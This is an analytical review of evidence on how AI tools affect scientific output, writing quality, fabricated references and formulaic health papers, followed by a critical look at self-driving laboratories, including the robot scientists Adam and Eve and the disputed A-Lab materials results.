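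Renault and colleagues showed with real data that adopters' output can appear to rise even when the method for identifying them doesn't detect AI use. When they rebuilt the original analysis for arXiv, adopters' output rose by about 43%. It rose by about 35% when they flagged papers at random instead, and by about 45% when they flagged every abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find". When they ran the AI detector on papers from before ChatGPT existed, output still rose by about 12%.

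Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the distortion is real but does not explain the whole increase. Their detector showed a rise 13–20% larger than a random flag that fired equally often. They also identified adopters by their 2023 papers and compared those scientists' output in the first half of 2022 with the first half of 2024. It rose by 17–25%, while the same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. This version has no control group, so it would include any general increase in output between 2022 and 2024. The most cautious version compares adopters with a group that includes scientists who adopted later, and gives a rise of about 7%, which the team regards as a lower bound.

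The increase is therefore probably real but smaller than the original paper reported. Kusumegi and colleagues now defend only the claim that there was an increase, and they don't claim that AI caused it.

The original study also found larger gains in output for scientists who probably did not grow up speaking English. Among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by 43% on arXiv and 89% on bioRxiv, compared with 24% on arXiv among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. People who find English harder to write may plausibly gain more from a writing tool. But the timing distortion grows with the share of papers flagged, so a group whose abstracts the detector flags more often would show a larger rise even if AI had no effect on output. The new estimates do not separate authors by language, so it is unclear how much of the difference would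 remain if they did.

### Who adopts AI?

Even with a perfect detector, comparing AI users with non-users could mislead, because scientists who choose to use AI may differ from the rest in ways that affect how much they publish. This is a **selection effect**. In a hypothetical group of 100 scientists, 20 publish six papers a year and 80 publish one. Half of the prolific scientists use AI, but only one in twenty of the others do. The users then average 4.6 papers a year and the non-users 1.6, even if AI has no effect on anyone's output.

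*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026 by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. The team trained a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. The model scored 0.875 against human experts, where 1 is perfect. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading projects 1.37 years earlier. Selection could explain part of the gap in output, since scientists who already published more may have been more likely to adopt AI.

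Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers, and the gap remained. This weakens selection as an explanation but doesn't rule it out, because scientists with similar records may still differ in ambition or in the laboratory that hired them.

The study also provides little evidence about chatbots. The model classified only 0.75% of the papers as using AI, and most of these used older machine-learning methods, such as programs that sort data into categories or recognise images. A biologist who asks ChatGPT to improve her English would count as a user only if her paper's title or abstract described an AI method. The factor of three therefore mostly describes researchers with strong computing skills or access to large datasets, and is not a forecast of how a language model would affect an average scientist.

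Selection effects can also make AI look harmful. If authors with weak results rely on AI most, AI-written papers can be worse on average than other papers even if AI improves every one of them. This could bias the evidence on writing and peer review.

### When good prose stops meaning much

Referees and editors have often treated fluent, sophisticated writing as a sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this still works, using preprints posted since 2023. They measured the complexity of each preprint's writing with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which uses sentence length and syllables per word, and took publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a stand-in for quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers.

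Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, where they could use referees' scores and include rejected papers. Editors who still treat sophisticated prose as a sign of quality will now often be misled. The team fears that editors will judge papers by the author's reputation or university instead, which would cancel some of the advantage that AI gives to outsiders.

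Journal acceptance is still a poor measure of whether a paper's findings are true, since about half of the published papers that SCORE tested did not replicate. The reversal also does not show that AI made any paper worse, because authors with little to report may let a chatbot write more of the text.

In *More Versus Better*, editors of the management journal *Organization Science* analysed all 6,957 first-round submissions to the journal between January 2021 and February 2026, including papers that were never published (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). They scored each abstract with Pangram, a commercial AI detector whose makers report that it classifies 99.84% of human-written text correctly. Scores range from 0% for text that seems fully human to 100% for text that seems fully machine-written. To check whether the abstracts were representative of the full papers, they also scored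 230 complete manuscripts. The abstract and manuscript scores agreed well on average, but not for every paper.

Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. ChatGPT was available for the last year of the earlier period, so that period is not a clean baseline. Submissions with more AI writing account for the whole increase, since those with little or no AI writing fell. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI caused the growth. AI surely caused some of it, but the same pattern would appear if existing authors used AI to write their usual papers while submissions grew for another reason.

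The journal's decisions since ChatGPT's release differed sharply by AI score:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 44% | 12% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3% |

Papers that scored above 30% made up a quarter of submissions but received only 11% of invitations to revise. Editors probably did not know which papers AI had written, so prejudice against AI is an unlikely explanation.

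Authors' writing also became harder to read. The average Flesch readability score in January 2026 was 1.28 standard deviations below its January 2021 level, which Gartenberg and colleagues call a decline in writing quality. Kusumegi and colleagues used the same formula but treated hard-to-read prose as complex writing, which had traditionally gone with better papers. Jana Thiel, who teaches at EDHEC Business School, objects to using the score as a measure of quality in *In defense of more and better AI* (2026). She argues that the formula rewards Anglo-American habits, such as short sentences and common words, and does not measure the depth of an argument. She writes that the editors would have needed to assess the ideas in the extra papers to show that those papers were worse.

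The editors' decisions are partly such an assessment, since editors reject papers for more than the writing. Gartenberg and colleagues found that a fully AI-written abstract raised the chance of rejection without review by about 19 percentage points, even after adjusting for readability, the authors' location and which editor handled the paper.

But the effect became statistically insignificant when they compared papers by the same author with more and less AI writing. Thiel thinks this result deserved a headline and not a footnote. She takes it to mean that the effect comes from which authors use AI heavily, so advising them to use less would not address the cause. Her reading goes a little too far, because the comparison can only include authors with several submissions, and an insignificant result from a smaller group does not prove that the effect is zero.

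If AI lets people submit weak papers that they would not otherwise have finished, the average submission can get worse even if each author's work is as good as before. This selection effect still burdens the journal, because editors must read more papers to find the same number of good ones. *Organization Science* has increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60.

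The journal's editors were 32 percentage points more likely to reject a paper without review if all its authors worked at institutions outside English-speaking countries, and using AI did not narrow the gap. Thiel suspects that these authors organise arguments in ways unfamiliar to the journal's readers, which better English alone would not fix. So AI may have helped these scientists write more papers, as the preprint counts suggest, without yet helping them get into this journal.

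Gartenberg and colleagues also looked for signs that career incentives drive heavy use of AI. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their papers in a list of leading journals, and some schools responded by publishing much more in those journals. The team matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had published equally often before the ranking but responded less to it. After ChatGPT appeared, the more responsive schools increased their AI-assisted submissions more than the matched schools did. The difference for papers that scored above 70% disappears without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, but it remains for papers with moderate scores. Earlier parts of the argument that rewarding publication counts lowers quality rested largely on simulations, while this comparison gives some empirical evidence that such rewards affect how scientists use AI.

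Few heavily AI-written papers have appeared in *Organization Science*. Of the papers it rejected, 1.9% of those with AI-writing scores over 70% were later published in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those with the lowest scores. The first figure represents only about eight papers, so the comparison is uncertain. None of those papers appeared in a selective journal.

### Narrower science or more original science?

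Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a narrower range of subjects. They mapped each paper to a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured the diameter of the region that a random batch of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers were concentrated in areas with plentiful data, and scientists who cited them were 22% less likely to engage with each other's work.

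This comparison of two groups of papers does not show that science as a whole became narrower. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, and scientists may have kept studying everything else. The worry is that far more scientists may choose topics with plentiful data in the future.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) present contrary evidence in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, which examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They looked for breaks after 2022 in long-term trends across five disciplines, which avoided having to identify which papers used AI. Vocabulary did change. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became markedly more frequent, including "underscore", and 199 became rarer, including "good" and "happen". But most other trends continued. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics, and in computer science it had been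 shrinking steadily since well before ChatGPT.

In health and life sciences, papers seemed to become more alike after 2022. Most of the apparent increase in similarity came from standard statements about licensing, data and author contributions, which journals increasingly require. Removing 105 stock phrases brought the trend close to those in physics and mathematics. Such statements could also distort other measures of originality that compare texts.

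Averages over millions of papers can also obscure problems in a small share of them. If 2% of papers in a field were worthless, the typical paper's length, vocabulary and number of tables would barely change. Bekkerman and colleagues show that AI has not visibly reorganised scientific writing, but some parts of the literature could still have serious problems.

Others find that research using AI is more original. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared about 698,000 papers that used AI methods with 430,000 that did not, all published between 2004 and 2024. They identified the AI papers by searching titles and abstracts for AI terms, then used language models to discard false matches. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that authors rarely cite together. AI papers were 16 percentage points more likely than comparable papers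 to rank in the most novel tenth of their field, and 9 points more likely to rank in the most cited tenth after three years.

The novelty result is weaker than it looks, as Ding and colleagues partly concede. A paper that applies image-recognition software to cells has to cite both computer science and biology, so it scores as novel even if its conclusion is routine. A second measure, whether a paper introduces a phrase that later papers reuse, gave AI papers an advantage of only 5 points. The advantage was largest for researchers who had modified an AI method to suit their problem and small for those who had used one off the shelf. Like Hao's study, this one covers AI only as a research method, so it doesn't identify scientists who used a chatbot for writing or ideas.

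The measures need not conflict, because papers that use AI may combine unusual sources and attract more citations while still concentrating on the same data-rich subjects. Their results may also all be false, since a paper can be novel and widely cited without anyone having confirmed its findings.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI became 12% more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and slightly less famous. This suggests that chatbots help scientists find work they would have missed. But according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the team counted only citations it could confirm as real.

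### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes produce plausible references to works that don't exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues searched for them in almost 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and reported the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an automated system that checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 that were probably fake. To reach that count, an AI model had to separate fabricated references from harmless discrepancies such as a shortened title, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

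In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold increase in about three years, though still less than 0.4% of papers. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers had not been corrected.

The real number is probably higher. According to Practical Neurology, the team included only references with an identifier from PubMed, the main biomedical database, and only papers that were free to read. The team checked how many of its flagged references were really fake, but not how many fakes it had missed. It also could not determine whether authors had trusted a chatbot, invented references deliberately or bought the whole paper from a business that produces papers for sale.

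An invented reference leaves the claim it is cited for without support, but the paper's main finding may still be correct. For example, a doctor who carefully analysed data from her own patients might have let a chatbot write her introduction. But researchers who did not open the papers they cite may also have neglected checks that outsiders can't see as easily, so the rate of invented references is best used as a sign that carelessness has become more common.

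### One health survey, thousands of papers

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) has collected medical measurements and questionnaires from Americans for decades, and anyone can download the data. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found that many recent papers use the data in the same way, reporting an association between one factor, such as a substance in the blood, and one illness. They found 341 such papers, including an average of four a year between 2014 and 2021 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

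Here the problem of multiple testing is spread over many authors. If together they test 500 measurements against 50 illnesses, about 1,250 of the 25,000 combinations will look statistically significant by chance, but an author who tests only one has no reason to adjust for the rest. Suchak and colleagues found that papers typically did not correct for multiple testing. Many also used only some of the survey's years or participants without explaining why, which could be a sign that researchers tried several analyses and reported the most favorable. Most diseases have many causes, so a study of one factor at a time may also mistake a side effect of poverty or age for a cause.

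Agreement among NHANES papers does not count as replication, because they all draw on the same survey. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* reports 411 NHANES papers that covered the same factor and illness as at least one other paper, including six papers on each of three factor-illness pairs. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182.

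Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, used publication trends from before 2023 to forecast how many papers would use each of 36 large health datasets. According to GRADE Working Group's *AI-Assisted Paper Mills Are Flooding Health Research Databases* (2026), nine of these datasets, including NHANES and the UK Biobank, stood out as likely targets for mass-produced papers. Spick and colleagues describe many of the papers as misleading or biologically implausible.

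These researchers inferred AI's role from the papers' timing and uniform style, without detecting AI use in the papers themselves. An analysis template, shared among authors or sold by a paper mill, could produce similar papers without AI. The researchers also did not test the reported associations in new participants, so nobody knows what share is false. Their evidence is still more relevant than readability scores to whether findings are true, because it concerns statistical mistakes known to produce false findings.

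### Models that had seen the answers

Machine learning had a reliability problem before chatbots. Researchers normally train a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest. **Data leakage** occurs when the model gets information it should not have, which makes the test too easy. For example, a model might be built to predict which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If its data include the antibiotics that doctors gave, it can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, but it would be useless for warning those doctors earlier.

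In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also reran studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. These studies had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models were hardly better.

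By 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running list of papers affected by leakage had grown to 648 in 30 fields. The list grows as people look for more cases, so its growth doesn't show that leakage became more common. The share of papers affected is also unknown, because nobody knows how many sound papers were checked or how many flawed ones were missed. Also in 2024, 19 researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, published a checklist to help authors find such errors before publication.

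Of the evidence here, the civil war study comes closest to testing whether findings are true, because it reran the analyses and showed that the reported advantage was false. It is also a reason for caution about the results of Hao and of Ding, because the AI papers they studied mostly use the same kind of methods. A model trained on data that includes the test answers will appear very accurate, which attracts citations. Some of the extra citations AI papers receive may therefore be due to unnoticed errors.

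### Journals and servers push back

Editors have begun to reject papers by type. Byrne and Stender, in a commentary on the NHANES study, *More science friction for less science fiction* (2025), mention journals overwhelmed by similar manuscripts. Spick and colleagues report that some publishers now discourage submissions that use open health datasets. Such policies also penalise honest researchers who have a good question but cannot afford to collect their own data. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* take a narrower approach, targeting duplicate papers and the misuse of statistics.

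On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The moderators' impression fits the prediction of Duede and colleagues, but arXiv did not measure thoroughness.

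The doubling is much larger than the 7–25% increase that Kusumegi and colleagues now estimate for individual adopters. Their data end in June 2024, and newer models may raise output more. The server also receives papers from people who would not have written any before, and from the fast-growing field of AI research, which the team excluded.

arXiv submissions did not fall after the limit took effect. Times Higher Education reported 42,152 in October, a record at the time and 4% more than in September. One month is not enough to judge the limit, and October is usually busy. But most scientists post fewer than two papers a month, so the limit can restrain only the most prolific submitters, and they can get around it by taking turns with co-authors. arXiv called the limit a stopgap.

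## Do automated laboratories produce more reliable results?

Laboratory staff still weigh, mix and pipette many samples by hand, and their notebooks often leave out details. Robots could make this work more consistent and record all of it, but they could also repeat one mistake thousands of times.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, software uses each result to choose the next experiment. Suppose chemists want a recipe for a solar-cell film that turns as much light as possible into electricity, and they can vary the temperature and the proportions of the ingredients. The laboratory works in a loop:

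1. Software fits a statistical model to the measurements so far. For every untried recipe, the model gives a predicted efficiency and a margin of uncertainty.
2. The software chooses a recipe. One common rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction and picks the highest total. A recipe with a predicted efficiency of 18%, give or take 1, scores 19. A recipe predicted to reach 16%, give or take 4, scores 20, so the laboratory tries the less certain recipe.
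3. Robots mix the ingredients, coat a piece of glass and heat it.
4. An instrument measures the film's efficiency.
5. The software adds the result to its data and returns to step 1, until the film is good enough or the money runs out.

This loop searches for the best recipe, while other systems test explanations. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces both approaches to two "robot scientists" that his group built, called Adam and Eve. Adam, which began work at the end of 2005, studied yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but not which genes encoded them. Adam's software looked up the genes for the same enzymes in other organisms and proposed the most similar yeast genes as candidates. It then predicted, for example, that yeast without the candidate gene would respond differently to a particular nutrient. Robots grew the altered yeast and ordinary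 yeast with and without the nutrient, and the software compared their growth.

*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that the robot scientist Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about 13 enzymes. If all 20 had been false, a significance threshold of 0.05 would have confirmed about one. The team checked three of the 12 by hand, and a literature search turned up evidence for another six.

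One of Adam's conclusions was wrong. The software proposed that a gene called YIL033C makes the enzyme glutaminase, and experiments with 11 nutrients supported this. But the gene also makes part of a protein that regulates the yeast's metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast did not include this kind of regulation, so the software could not generate this alternative explanation. The gene may do both jobs, but repeating the 11 experiments would not have settled the question.

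### What robots do better than people

Robots handle liquids more consistently than people do. *Establishment and Validation of an Automated System for the Antifactor IIa Assay* compared manual and automated versions of a test that measures the potency of a medicinal gel. On a logarithmic scale, the automated system gave readings of 2.996 on one day, 3.013 on another and 2.992 with a different analyst, while the manual readings were less consistent. In *An automatic semen processing system versus a manual method for semen processing*, a randomised trial, the share of sperm that swam forward differed by only 0.14 percentage points on average between two automated runs. The paper also cites as evidence of good agreement that 95.41% of the paired results fell within the "95% limits of agreement", but this proves little because researchers calculate those limits from the same data so that they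 contain about 95% of the results.

Precision matters especially when a laboratory reports the best of many attempts. Suppose 100 solar-cell recipes all have a true efficiency of 15%, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of the 100 readings will average about 17.5%, a false gain of 2.5 points that looks like a discovery. Robots that halved the error would cut this gain to about 1.25 points. Measuring the winning recipe several more times would remove most of the false gain, and a robot can do that overnight.

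Automated laboratories can also keep much fuller records. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) describes a log that divides Adam's work into 9,312 units, nested ten levels deep. The log connects each growth measurement to the hypothesis it tested and to conditions such as temperature and humidity. Researchers who tried to repeat cancer experiments had to abandon some of them partly because the original papers lacked such details. Adam also repeated the experiments of an earlier, semi-automated robot and confirmed its results, though the same research group ran both machines.

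The log can also include failures. A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried 353 recipes for new materials in 17 days, and only 30% produced the intended material. A chemist might have published only the successes, but A-Lab's software used the failures to identify which pairs of ingredients react, and so ruled out up to 80% of the possible recipes for some materials. Laboratories that publish such logs reduce publication bias.

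Many biologists could use robots for at least part of their work. Groth and Cox (2017), in *Indicators for the use of robotic labs in basic biomedical research*, searched 1,628 papers for methods that two commercial robotic laboratories offered or planned to offer. They found at least one such method in 86–89% of the papers, but no more than 3% used only these methods. Groth and Cox expected robots to make research more reproducible, but did not test this.

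### A robot repeats the breast cancer literature

Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues used the robot Eve, which King's group had built to search for drugs, to repeat other people's experiments in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (2022). Text-mining software extracted 35,925 statements from 12,260 papers on breast cancer, each about a drug raising or lowering the activity of a gene. The researchers chose 74 that concerned genes important in breast cancer and compounds they could easily buy. Eve did not choose its own experiments, and people still did some of the work.

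Two teams tested the statements months apart in the same laboratory, using slightly different protocols. Robots added each drug to cancer cells and measured the gene's activity a day later. Both teams used two cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing for years. One line, MCF7, has receptors for the hormone oestrogen, and the other, MDA-MB-231, does not. To judge significance, the researchers counted how many measurements went up and how many down. If a drug has no effect, the probability that all six measurements move in the same direction is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 0.03.

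Roper and colleagues define "repeatable" and "reproducible" differently from the National Academies, whose definitions they thought focused too much on data analysis. None of their own categories means rerunning the original code on the original data.

| Their term | What Eve's experiments had to show | In standard vocabulary | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | A significant effect in at least one cell line for at least one team | No equivalent | 43 |
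| Reproducible | The effect the paper reported, in the same cell line | Replicable | 6 |
| Minor robust | The effect the paper reported in MCF7, found in MDA-MB-231 | Robust | 4 |
| Major robust | The effect the paper reported in other cells, found in either line | Robust | 12 |

The paper's headline figure of 22 reproducible or robust statements is the sum of the last three rows. One statement, that the cancer drug vorinostat lowers the activity of the gene *CCND1*, appears in two rows, so there are 21 different statements.

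The figure of 43 is a weak result because each statement had up to four chances to reach a p-value below 0.05, one for each team in each cell line. If no drug had any effect, the probability of at least one significant result in four tests would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, so up to 14 of the 74 statements would count as "repeatable" by luck.

An effect also counted as repeatable if it ran opposite to the one in the paper. For example, one paper reported that resveratrol, a plant compound, raises the activity of *PTEN*, a tumour-suppressing gene, but Eve's experiments showed a fall in both cell lines. About 13 of the 43 statements were reversed in this way, while 21 held in the paper's direction. Someone who guessed the directions of these effects by tossing a coin would get at least 21 right about one time in nine. Some of the reversals may be real, because a drug can affect two kinds of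 cancer cell differently.

Only two of the 43 statements reached significance for both teams in the same cell line. One was about the effect of vorinostat on *CCND1*, and the other was about a drug that lowered *p53* activity, though the paper had reported a rise in a variant of the gene. Low statistical power may explain some of the other cases, but the two teams seldom got the same clear result even though they used the same robot in the same building.

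The p-values may also be too small. Each team combined three repeat experiments. This test cannot give a p-value below 0.25 from three measurements, so the teams must have counted several measurements from each experiment. Measurements from one batch of cells share whatever was unusual about that batch. A robot can easily take dozens of measurements from one batch, but a few new batches would provide better evidence.

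Six statements held in the same cell line, which puts the replication rate somewhere between 6 in 74 (8%) and 6 in 19 (32%). The lower figure is too low because many of the 74 statements came from papers about other cells, so Eve could not test them in the same line. The researchers read the original papers only for the 43 "repeatable" statements, and 19 of those used MCF7. Roper and colleagues also warn that cell lines change over the years, so a failure in Eve's cells does not show that the original was wrong.

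The strongest argument for this approach is its low cost. Roper and colleagues estimate that a more automated version could test all 35,925 statements in five years for about $10 million, or $278 each. The project that repeated cancer experiments by hand spent $52,574 per completed paper, though it repeated each paper's main results rather than testing one simple statement. The $278 figure is also only a forecast, but even if the true cost is ten times higher, several independent laboratories could test the same statement for less than the cost of repeating one paper by hand.

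### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. The laboratory works with solid powders, such as oxides and phosphates. Its targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures, and the team cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind.

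For each target, software trained on published recipes suggested up to five combinations of ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the product. An instrument fired X-rays at the powder. Atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays at particular angles, and software compared the resulting pattern of peaks with those of known and predicted materials. If the target made up less than half of the product, other software suggested a new recipe based on the reactions observed so far. According to the current version of the paper, A-Lab made 36 compounds, 30 of them from the initial recipes.

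Chemists quickly objected that A-Lab had misread its samples. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. Their main argument is that A-Lab overlooked disorder. In an ordered crystal, each metal has its own positions, like magnesium atoms on the black squares of a chessboard and nickel atoms on the white ones. In a disordered crystal, the two metals occupy the squares at random. The database contains only ordered crystals, because its calculations must put a whole atom on each square. Real crystals are often disordered, and chemists had already made many of the disordered versions.

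X-ray patterns can often distinguish ordered crystals from disordered ones, because an ordered crystal usually produces extra peaks. The ordered form of a magnesium nickel oxide, for example, should have a peak near 21 degrees, which A-Lab's sample lacked. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had made a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists had studied for years. If two metals have similar numbers of electrons, however, the ordered and disordered crystals produce nearly identical X-ray patterns, so other tests are necessary.

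Leeman and colleagues examined 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classified as full successes, two of which had needed human help. They found at least one problem with 35 of them:

- For 24, there was no evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version existed.
- For 18, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly.
- For 8, the team had replaced the predicted structure with a different one when the original did not fit.
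- For 3, the identification was right but someone had already reported the compound.

Five of the compounds were closely related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the software had analysed the patterns at the level of a complete novice.

Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. He conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve on its own.

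Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal *Author Correction* in January 2026. They report that they reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the software's 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They removed one compound from the paper because it had been in the software's training data by mistake, which brought the result to 36 of 57 targets. They explained that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily new to science.

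The correction settles the argument about novelty in the critics' favour but leaves part of the argument about identification open. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues count it as a known compound that A-Lab made by accident. Both analyses have weaknesses. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, while the A-Lab team was checking its own work, although other scientists reviewed the new analysis. The A-Lab team's new figures imply that 90% of the robot's positive results were right, if making the target in a disordered form counts as success. According to Leeman and colleagues, none of those results was a new material.

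Most of the problems came from human choices. People counted a material as new if it was missing from a database, counted a disordered product as a success, and let software report identifications before an expert had checked them. The experiments took 17 days, but more than two years passed before the correction, and a summary attached to the article still credits A-Lab with 41 novel compounds. According to *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026), the A-Lab group has since published an X-ray analysis method that flags ambiguous results for a human expert.

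### The same mistakes without robots

Chemists who work by hand run into the same problems when they rely on these databases. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting metals together. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds met both conditions, ten formed disordered versions of the predicted crystals, and three others turned out to be already known when the researchers searched the literature more thoroughly. The Materials Project listed one of these known compounds as "theoretical", although a database of experimentally confirmed crystals already contained it.

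This comparison between people and robots is unfair because Di Gianluca and colleagues worked with different chemical elements and applied a stricter standard than the A-Lab team. It still suggests that unreliable predictions would mislead either group. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports the same problem with novelty, since many of the compounds its team made were already known, although the Materials Project had marked them as theoretical.

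The choice of targets seems to matter more than the way chemists make them. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a study of one well-understood family of compounds, where 15 of 16 predictions held up under their strict definition. In another study, which looked for sulfides and selenides in chemical systems with no known three-element compounds, none of the 15 predictions did. The two studies had very different base rates.

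Researchers can reduce the confusion by stating exactly what they claim. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends that each study say whether it reports a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim. The A-Lab paper would have caused much less trouble if it had claimed from the start to have made materials rather than discovered them.

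### How to measure a laboratory's performance

Engineers have proposed many ways to score self-driving laboratories, and most of the scores concern speed. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, use two ratios to compare a laboratory's software with another way of choosing experiments:

- The **acceleration factor** is the number of experiments the other method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the software needs. If random search takes 60 experiments and the software takes 10, the factor is 6.
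- The **enhancement factor** is the best result the software has found after a certain number of experiments, divided by the best result the other method has found after the same number.

A review of 111 studies found a median acceleration factor of 6. However, only 40% of the studies compared their software with a baseline, and laboratories whose software performed badly may have been less likely to publish a comparison. Most of the comparisons used random search, which is a weak baseline because chemists do not choose recipes at random, and many replayed old data instead of running new experiments. Neither the acceleration factor nor the enhancement factor measures whether the best result is real. The enhancement factor may even rise if the software is good at finding measurements that look good by chance.

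Other measures describe how well the machinery works. *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) reports how ScatterLab, a laboratory that makes gold nanoparticles, performed on measures that Volk and Abolhasani had proposed, including degree of autonomy, throughput, precision and how long the laboratory can run without help. ScatterLab made 7 samples without human assistance and 56 with it. In theory, it could make about 500 unassisted before its ten-litre waste container filled up. Each sample took about 44 minutes, compared with 17 minutes in theory. Because of such gaps, it is important to report a laboratory's actual performance as well as its theoretical performance.

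Of these measures, precision is the most relevant to reliability, but precise measurements can still be wrong, as with a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) recommends adding gradual drift to a simulated laboratory's measurements and recording how much performance suffers. This test is useful because software may mistake instrument drift for an improvement in the recipe. A laboratory could also publish the share of its positive results that are confirmed by a different instrument or an outside expert. A rough version of this figure is available for A-Lab, but only because critics' complaints led to a correction.

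More autonomous laboratories will need such checks more, because the longer a laboratory runs without people, the more samples it can misidentify before anyone notices. King describes Coscientist, a 2023 system that connected language models to laboratory equipment to plan and carry out chemistry experiments. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes "dark laboratories", which are meant to run for long periods and handle their own faults.

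### Do other laboratories get the same results?

Better pipetting and fuller records should make findings more replicable, but there is little evidence that they do. The studies of the medicinal gel and the sperm samples compared automated with manual work, but each covered one procedure and neither tested whether findings replicate. Roper and colleagues used a robot to test 74 statements from published papers, but no group tested the same statements by hand, so we don't know whether manual tests would have agreed with the papers more or less often. Adesiji and colleagues compared ways of choosing experiments and did not test whether the results were true.

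A direct comparison would randomly assign hypotheses to robotic or manual laboratories. Independent teams with their own equipment and analysis code would then repeat every experiment, including those with null results, without knowing which laboratory had done the original work. The share of findings that replicated in each group would show whether automation had made results more reliable.

Laboratories struggle to reproduce each other's results even when they follow the same instructions. *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform* notes that replicability studies are rare in synthetic biology, the engineering of living cells. In the most prominent ones, participants used identical methods and got markedly different results. People can carry out the same written instructions differently, for example by shaking a tube harder or more gently. Sharing a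 protocol as code that automated equipment runs could remove some of this variation.

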